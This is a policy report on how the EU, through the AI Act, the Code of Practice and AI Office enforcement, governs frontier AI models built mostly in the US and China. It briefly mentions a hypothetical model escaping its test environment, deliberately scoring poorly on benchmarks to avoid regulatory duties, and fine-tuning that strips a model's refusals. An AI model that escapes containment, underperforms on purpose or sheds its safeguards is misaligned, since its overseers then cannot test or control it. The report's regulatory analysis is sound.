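# Europe's Role in Governing Frontier AI Between the United States and China

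## Europe, the United States and China in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks competently, from writing software to answering questions about a photograph, and other firms can build it into their own products. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make most of the leading models, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek make most of the rest. Europe's best-known developer, Paris-based Mistral, is much smaller. But the European Union has passed the most detailed binding law on these models, the AI Act of 2024, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A central dispute in European AI policy is how far the law and ASML's position let Europeans shape a technology that others mostly build.

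Much of that dispute concerns compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models and the processing they supply. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication of two numbers. The AI Act classifies a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model, with extra safety duties for its developer, unless the developer shows otherwise. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so one H100 at full speed would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would need just under 12 days, and longer in practice, since no training run keeps every chip busy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey,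 puts the world's current capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in October 2026 that new capacity doubles every nine months.

### Who decides in the European Union

The EU has 27 member states. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes laws and enforces some of them directly. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend and pass the Commission's proposals, and most laws need the approval of both. Member states apply most EU law within their territory and remain responsible for national security.

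That last reservation matters for frontier AI because many of the most serious worries about it concern cyberattacks and weapons. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a study from the research institutes RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, points out that the AI Office has no mandate for defence or national security, unlike its British and American counterparts. The study adds that the EU's habit of deciding by consensus slows its response in a geopolitical crisis.

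The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway are outside the EU. The UK left in 2020, has passed no general AI law, and runs an AI Security Institute that tests leading American models. Norway adopts much of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area but has no vote on it. Switzerland is outside that area and deals with the EU by treaty. All three belong to the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation of 46 states that is easily confused with the EU's Council. Some statistics for "Europe" include these countries and others do not, which changes several of the comparisons with the United States and China.

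### Measures of position

A country can lead in AI research and trail in chips, so it helps to assess dominance separately for leading models, installed compute, investment, chips, talent and cloud market share. Stanford HAI counts models and investment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace where chips end up. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) measures sales of cloud services, meaning computing that customers rent over the internet.

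| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released | 50 | 30 | 2 | 2025, Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI compute, by location | 72% | about 10% | nearly 5% (EU) | US and China: total since 2022, as of October 2026, Epoch AI; EU: 2025, Negele and colleagues |
| Private AI investment | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $20.9bn | 2025, Stanford HAI |
| AI chip output | Nvidia, the benchmark | Huawei, under 4% of Nvidia's | no maker among the five in Epoch AI's ownership data | 2026 estimate, Epoch AI; ownership data to end of 2025, Epoch AI |
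| Top AI researchers, by workplace | more than half | about 12% | 8% on the continent, 8% in the UK | 2022, Negele and colleagues |
| Sales in the European cloud market | 70% (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | no separate figure | 15% | July 2025, Synergy Research Group |

Two of the European figures come from a narrative review by Negele and colleagues, which RAND Europe published in December 2025. Between July and November 2025, the researchers searched databases and existing bibliographies, chose about 300 English-language items that they judged relevant and credible, and drew the findings together by argument. They took no measurements of their own. The compute figure rests on one dataset, and the estimate of how far European models trail rests on one benchmarking site. The preprint posted in May 2026 has the same content and no newer data. The two institutes paid for the work from their own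 income and philanthropic gifts. The review ends with a call for the Commission's president to order a preparedness report on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work. A study with that aim might be expected to dwell on Europe's weaknesses, but the 2026 figures mostly support its findings.

**Models.** Negele and colleagues put European developers 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. They base this on Magistral Medium, Mistral's most advanced model at the time, which scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, compared with 85.1 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. One firm's model in one year is limited evidence, and an estimate in months quickly becomes outdated when models improve this fast.

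The 2026 evidence bears only indirectly on the estimate that Mistral lags by 6 to 12 months, which describes 2025 and is not a current figure. Europe produced two notable models in 2025, one French and one British, so the EU produced only one. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that American models led Chinese ones by less than three percentage points. By late September the gap looked larger on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), while Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its own model, ahead of two other Chinese open-weight models, according to *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). None of this evidence suggests that a European developer is catching up.

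Yearly model counts published at different times are not directly comparable because Epoch AI, which maintains the underlying list, keeps adding older models to it. Negele and colleagues cite 40 American, 15 Chinese and 3 European models for 2024. Judging by that count, China seems to have doubled its output in 2025, but Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major region that year.

Negele and colleagues also connect the lag to revenue. OpenAI had $10 billion in annualised revenue by June 2025, while Mistral had $30 million for the whole of 2024, and they infer that the winner takes most of the market. But revenue seems to depend on a good deal more than distance from the frontier. They cite an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by only 3 to 6 months, yet Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic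 together earn from AI.

The EU hosts nearly 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines. That over-representation may overstate Europe's share, because governments there have long financed the big supercomputers. The older shares for the United States and China (75 and 14 per cent) are close to Epoch AI's newer ones (72 and about 10 per cent).

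The nearest thing to a 2026 check for Europe is a count of data centres. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios of Europe's AI future, lists existing and announced AI data centres of 10 megawatts or more and measures compute by the electrical power it draws. It forecasts about 2 gigawatts in Europe by the end of 2026, against about 30 gigawatts worldwide at the start of the year. These figures give Europe a share of just under 7 per cent, but their dates do not match. If the world total grows 2.2 times over the year, which the project estimates is the current rate, Europe's share at the end of 2026 would be about 3 per cent. The project itself assumes 5 per cent. Its "Europe" includes Norway and the UK, so the EU's own share must be smaller. Five per cent is still reasonable as an order of magnitude, but for the EU alone it is more likely too high than too low.

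China's compute figure is the least certain of the three. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) caution that the data on Chinese clusters cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Europe 2031 puts China at 11 per cent of world compute by power but about 5 per cent by chip performance, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

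A data centre in Europe counts towards Europe's share of AI compute by location even when an American company owns it. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

Europe's private AI investment in 2025 exceeded China's by more than $8 billion, according to Stanford HAI, but the lead is probably an artefact of counting only private money. Chinese state-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. European governments spent far less, about $3.7 billion on AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, and the UK accounted for $1.6 billion of that. If Stanford HAI's European investment total includes the UK, as its count of models does, the EU's private investment in 2025 was nearer $15 billion than $21 billion. The regions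 differ even more in growth than in size. Private investment rose 160 per cent in the United States in 2025, 32 per cent in China and 7 per cent in Europe.

**Chips.** American firms design most AI chips, and Nvidia alone supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading chips, so the United States also depends on a foreign supplier. Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power since official Nvidia exports paused. Huawei's output is still small, and Epoch AI thinks it could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Europe's strength is earlier in the supply chain, in the chipmaking machines that ASML builds.

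**Talent.** Europe does better on talent than on any other measure if the count is broad. Stanford HAI lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. The eight EU countries in its ranking have about 120,000 in total, led by Germany with 48,520, and Switzerland has more per inhabitant than any other country in the data. The dataset does not cover China. Europe's share is smaller among elite researchers, whom Negele and colleagues define by publication at the most selective conferences (see the table, which uses 2022 figures). Europe trains many of the researchers who go on to work in American laboratories, but 89 per cent fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017, according to Stanford HAI.

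Most firms will reach frontier models through cloud services, which gives cloud providers some control over access. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to about 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there since. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each have 2 per cent of the European market. Worldwide, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63 per cent of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*.

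### How Washington and Beijing govern AI

The United States has no general federal statute governing frontier models, and the federal government relies on voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump promised to name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). Binding rules come from states such as New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government does have binding rules that restrict exports of advanced semiconductors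 to China, because it regards AI leadership as a matter of national security.

Beijing regulates generative AI services that are offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, companies that offer generative AI to people in mainland China are responsible for the content their services produce. Providers of services that can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt developers who do not offer their systems to the public, so a laboratory can train and test a powerful model largely outside these rules. New rules on services that imitate human company took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post (2026), in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as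 new rules loom*, reported that two of the largest providers were withdrawing features beforehand. Beijing also has an industrial policy that aims to make China the world leader in AI by 2030 and to produce its own chips.

Unlike the United States and China, the EU attaches the duty to the model. Under the AI Act, the duty applies once a developer places the model on the EU market, and a public authority can enforce it.

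### Building frontier AI and influencing it

Building frontier AI means training a model near the top of the field and deciding what goes into it, who may use it and on what terms. This takes compute, money and researchers, and Europe is far behind the United States on the first two. Influencing frontier AI means changing how someone else trains, tests, sells or uses a model. A legislature can do this by setting conditions for entry to a large market, and a supplier can do it by withholding a machine that nobody else makes. Government scientists may also do it by finding a dangerous flaw in a model before release, if the developer acts on the finding.

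Building frontier models and controlling the technology do not always go together. ASML trains no frontier models, but nobody could make the chips for them without its machines. A model that a Paris company trained on rented American servers would count as European-built, but the servers' owner could still switch them off. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so its models add little to any European government's control over the technology.

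Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe can have much influence without building frontier AI itself. They argue that its dependence on American technology, its divided institutions and the risk of retaliation limit what the EU can gain by using its market or ASML as leverage, and that it risks becoming a "rule-taker" unless it strengthens its position. The opposite view is that Europe has influence because foreign developers would lose money by leaving its market, the second-largest economic area in the world. Much depends on how a developer weighs the cost of meeting a European demand against the revenue at stake, and it may decide differently about a transparency form than about a limit on what its model may do.

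## What the AI Act demands of the most powerful models

The AI Act places its duties for models on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. A firm in San Francisco or Hangzhou takes on the same duties as one in Paris when it first makes a model available in the EU, even as a free download. All providers of general-purpose AI models have a basic set of duties, mostly about documentation, and providers of systemic-risk models also have safety duties.

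### How the Act defines these models

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and is competent at many tasks. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. It includes no measure of generality, so a company with a modest model could not tell from the text alone whether the law applied.

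The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so the threshold reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation because it decided that the smaller models in its first list of examples, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were a poor guide to what the law should cover.

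The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds it but does not meet the definition of a general-purpose model, because transcription is one narrow task. A model below the threshold would meet the definition if it proved broadly competent. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces the law according to its own reading. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

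Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve, and the Commission confirms in its guidelines that it is not a fixed level of capability.

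Under Article 51, a model can enter the category in two ways. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation. Some of them also appear in Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, including the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

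Once a provider knows that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, Article 52 gives it two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission will consider evidence that the model is weaker than its compute suggests, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model harmless, because the provider of such a model must have safeguards anyway. The safety duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission has designated a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

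The AI Act regulates systemic-risk models separately from high-risk AI systems. An AI system is a product that people use, and the Act classes it as high-risk because of its purpose, such as sorting job applications, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. The power of the model inside it does not affect this classification, so even a simple program that ranks applicants can be high-risk. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, the model's developer must meet the duties for models and the software firm must meet those for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the model duties kept their original dates. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025,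 and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### The threshold in numbers

A developer that trained a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days would use about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold of 10^25, if the cluster reached 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. The rest would be lost to failures, restarts and moving data between chips. At that rate the cluster would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^18, operations a second for about 7.8 million seconds. It would pass the threshold on day 29.

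The developer cannot wait until day 29 to notify the Commission. Developers have to reserve chips months ahead, so they know roughly how much compute they will use, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then. The notification has to give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how the developer calculated it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute use in case the total exceeds it.

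Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is about twice the threshold for GPT-4 and about fifty times the threshold for Grok 4. The cluster in the example would need about two months to train GPT-4 and about four years to train Grok 4. Both models came out before August 2025, so the Act gives their developers until August 2027 to comply.

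Under Recital 111, the cumulative total includes the computation used for pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Without that rule, a developer could stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, put the cost of a run at the threshold at tens of millions of euros, which few companies and hardly any universities can afford.

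### The duties, step by step

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this covers the model's architecture, how the company trained and tested it, and the data, compute and energy used. The provider must also give a separate set of documents, without waiting for a request, to firms that build the model into their own products. These documents explain the model's purpose, capabilities and limits, and how to integrate it, so that those firms can meet their own obligations.

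Article 53 also requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under that law, authors and publishers can reserve their works from text and data mining, the automated copying of material for analysis. Providers must find and respect those reservations. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, using a template from the AI Office. The summary is the only one of these documents that the public sees. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

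Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. This last duty matters a good deal for the others, because anyone who steals a model's parameters has the model and can remove its safeguards.

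These duties apply throughout the model's life, which the Commission considers to begin with the main pre-training run, so a provider cannot meet them by testing the model thoroughly just once, shortly before release.

The reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which Article 3 defines by the harm an AI system causes: death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. A model that escaped from its test environment but damaged nothing would not obviously qualify, even though an engineer would want to know about it. The Code of Practice, discussed below, partly fills this gap by asking signatories to also report serious security breaches, including theft of the model's parameters.

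| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | yes | no | yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Representative in the EU (providers from outside it) | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
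| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, which tests are good enough or who should run them. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, researchers and campaigners, offers answers that companies can choose to adopt. It came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board then accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Companies may rely on the Code only until the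 EU publishes a formal technical standard.

The Safety and Security chapter first requires the company to write a framework explaining how it will judge and control the risks of its models, and to send it to the AI Office. For each model, the company must then assess four risks and look for others. The four are help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The company analyses each risk by testing the model, and the testers must try to draw out its full abilities, because a model can look harmless if it isn't tested hard enough.

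The company then compares the results with its acceptance criteria. It has to set out in advance the levels of risk it will accept, mostly in terms of what the model can do, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing. If the model exceeds those levels, the company has to add safeguards and test again, or hold the model back. Under the Code, independent outsiders should also evaluate the model, unless it is demonstrably no more dangerous than one that has already passed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Before release, the company sends the AI Office a model report that describes the tests and safeguards and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It has to update the report when those reasons change.

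The Code lets each company choose its own acceptance criteria, but requires the company to write them down, apply them and explain its reasoning to a regulator. Two companies could therefore set quite different limits and both follow the Code. Outside evaluators are a partial check, but there may not be enough of them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as thin, even thinner than the AI Office's own small unit for systemic-risk models.

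Twenty-one companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs complained in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Several of the 21 companies, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are far from the frontier and owe no duties under Article 55, so the total is a poor measure of the safety chapter's reach.

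Signing has some practical rewards. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned others to expect more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies also expected smaller fines if they signed, and that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is partly fair, since a voluntary code that brings lighter supervision is a form of pressure. But xAI still rejected part of the code, and Meta rejected all of it.

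### Hard cases

DeepSeek's V3.1, which scored close to Claude Opus 4.1 on MMLU-Pro, shows how a capable model can stay below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, on which V3.1 builds, on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and that about 37 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Later training adds to the total but would have to triple it before the legal presumption applied. A developer can also save compute by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one that somebody else paid to train.

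The Commission could designate such a model, but the safety duties would apply only from the day it notified the provider, whereas providers of models that cross the threshold owe them immediately. If the model's parameters were already free to download, people could have copied it thousands of times before the duties applied.

Thousands of firms adapt models that they did not train, for example by fine-tuning them. The Commission regards such a firm as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication is that the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which would be about 10^25 FLOP for the 3.1 × 10^25 model in the worked example. Few adaptations come near a third today, and the Commission acknowledges that the test is mainly for the future. A firm that crosses the threshold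 has to document only its own changes and data, but if the original was a systemic-risk model, the firm takes on the safety duties too.

The one-third rule produces odd results for the largest models. A firm adapting a model of Grok 4's size could use up to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, 17 times the systemic-risk threshold, without exceeding the one-third limit. But if the firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is fifty times lower. A developer that does not disclose its compute may therefore cause its customers to become providers sooner. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also do not specify whether several small modifications by the same firm add up.

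A little fine-tuning, using a tiny fraction of the original compute, can remove a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. The Commission's general test might cover this, since it refers to a significant change in systemic risk, but the one-third compute threshold would not. The Commission justifies that threshold by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of small ones and account for them in its risk assessment.

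The Act excuses some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, from the documentation duties and the need for a representative. Its reasoning is that publishing the parameters, architecture and instructions for use already makes a model transparent. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its provider must not charge for it, even indirectly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, a condition that Meta put in its Llama licences. A model also fails to qualify if its provider is the only host and shows advertisements to users. Providers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because published parameters reveal little about that data.

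The Act gives systemic-risk models no open-source exemption. This is consistent, since transparency does not make a dangerous capability less dangerous. But it is unclear how a provider can keep reducing risks throughout a model's life once other people hold copies that the provider cannot update, monitor or switch off. In practice, the provider has to do nearly all of that work before release.

Capability can also grow after the first training run. When the original developer trains a model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. A model can therefore cross 10^25 FLOP after release, and the developer has to notify the Commission when it expects this to happen. A developer can improve a model without using more training compute by letting it spend longer on each problem, connecting it to a web browser or writing better software around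 it. If the model is already in the systemic-risk class, the continuous duty to assess risk covers these changes. If it is below the threshold, it can again enter the class only by designation, although the criteria include autonomy and access to tools.

It is even less clear whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. The duties depend on placing a model on the market, and the Commission counts internal use as doing so only if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model solely to speed up its own research in California would therefore seem to fall outside the duties. If it planned to release the model in Europe later, however, it should already have begun the risk assessment with the main training run.

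### Compute as a proxy for danger

The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but relies on it for practical reasons. A company can estimate the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a regulator can check it against chip orders and electricity use. Because compute is expensive, a threshold also spares small firms without a separate exemption. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports using compute for now on similar grounds. It argues that the volume of training data would be a worse measure, because quality matters more, and that companies must track compute anyway to calculate their energy consumption.

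The same submission calls for an alternative test of capability but acknowledges that benchmarks are a shaky basis for law. Models quickly reach the top scores, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and there is no standard way to run them. A developer could also train a model to do well on a known test, or poorly if a high score brought extra duties, whereas it is harder to disguise a training run that uses 10,000 chips for three months.

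The main objection to the threshold is that the link between compute and capability keeps shifting. Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, as DeepSeek did, so a fixed figure misses a growing number of capable models. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models, but 10^25 FLOP is an absolute number, so the threshold also covers models that no longer matter much. If the frontier is at several times 10^26, a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is probably not among the most advanced, yet its provider has to notify the Commission and prove that the model is an exception. The Act allows that argument only "exceptionally", but the exception could end up covering a large share of the models above the threshold.

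A company that the threshold catches unnecessarily has spent tens of millions of euros on training and can afford to write a letter to the Commission with benchmark results attached. But if the threshold misses a dangerous model, its developer has no safety duties for that model until the Commission notices it. This seems to favour keeping the threshold fairly low and putting more effort into designating models individually, which needs staff who can test models that companies have not reported.

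Article 51 obliges the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a secondary rule that the Parliament or the Council can block. The AI Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25 in July 2026. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude models of GPT-4's size and still cover those of Grok 4's, but it would put DeepSeek's V3 thirty times below the threshold instead of three. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would cover V3, along with many models whose providers would have to argue for an exemption. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold, which would let it cover efficient models without lowering the threshold for everyone. For this to work, it would need tests that stay useful for longer than a year or two.

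## The AI Office's powers and their first test

The duties on model developers took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to compel them. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out this enforcement. Christoph sees central enforcement as an advantage over the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which 27 national systems enforce with uneven resources and consistency.

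National authorities supervise most AI systems, but according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the AI Office also supervises any system that a company builds on its own model, which would cover most frontier developers' chatbots. For those systems, officials can inspect the company's premises and interview people there, powers that Articles 91 to 93 do not give them for the models themselves.

### From a question to a ban

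The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91, which it can make without suspecting a breach. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires the developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

Firms that build products on another company's model can prompt a request by complaining to the Commission under Article 89. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties for models, so the public cannot use it to report a developer's poor safety testing. The developer's own engineers and contractors can report it anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. That may prove the most useful channel,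 because outsiders rarely learn what happens in a developer's tests.

If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand the model's parameters, its source code and access to the servers that host it. Evaluators can inspect and alter the model's internal state while they interact with it, and can have as much access as the developer's own staff, or more. To keep the test questions secret, the Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logs that would show what the evaluators did.

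The same act requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous twelve months. This is sensible, but it may further reduce the small number of qualified experts, because many of them learned to test frontier models by working for a frontier developer.

Before August, the Commission lacked the power to demand access to AI models. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. The AFP report *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (Boursorama, 2026) describes months of negotiation before ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got permission to test the model, whose distribution abroad the American government had tightly restricted. An EU official told AFP that the same thing could happen again. Article 92 would not necessarily prevent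 it, because the Act largely does not cover models that nobody offers in the EU.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal works for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would not remove existing copies of an open-weight model.

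Before ordering anything, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no need for further action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, which lets a company settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

Under the implementing act, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding that the developer has infringed the Act.

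Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He also thinks an order to stop using a system until its maker proves compliance could hurt more than a single penalty. This seems right for a frontier developer, whose customers can switch to a rival's model within days.

### Fines and court review

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that has breached the Act intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission first opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply and can see the evidence in the Commission's file, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read some confidential documents. The Commission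 has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. The period starts again whenever the Commission takes a step in the investigation.

Refusing to cooperate is a separate offence. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but Mondaq's later summary gives the full 3 per cent. Article 101 supports Mondaq's figure, because it sets the same maximum for ignored requests and blocked evaluations as for the other breaches it lists.

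Christoph calculates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The figure is fairly reliable because Alphabet publishes audited accounts, but most of that turnover comes from advertising and has little to do with frontier models.

The ceiling for OpenAI is much less certain. Negele and colleagues reported annualised revenue of $10 billion for June 2025, and three per cent of that is $300 million. But OpenAI is a private company, and annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, which can differ a good deal from a year's accounts. A fine imposed in 2027 would also depend on turnover in 2026. OpenAI has grown quickly since mid-2025, so the true ceiling is probably several times higher. The Commission could demand less than the ceiling, because the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

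For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, because that exceeds 3% of turnover. For Mistral, with 2024 revenue of about $30 million, that would be more than half a year's sales, a far larger share of revenue than Alphabet could be fined.

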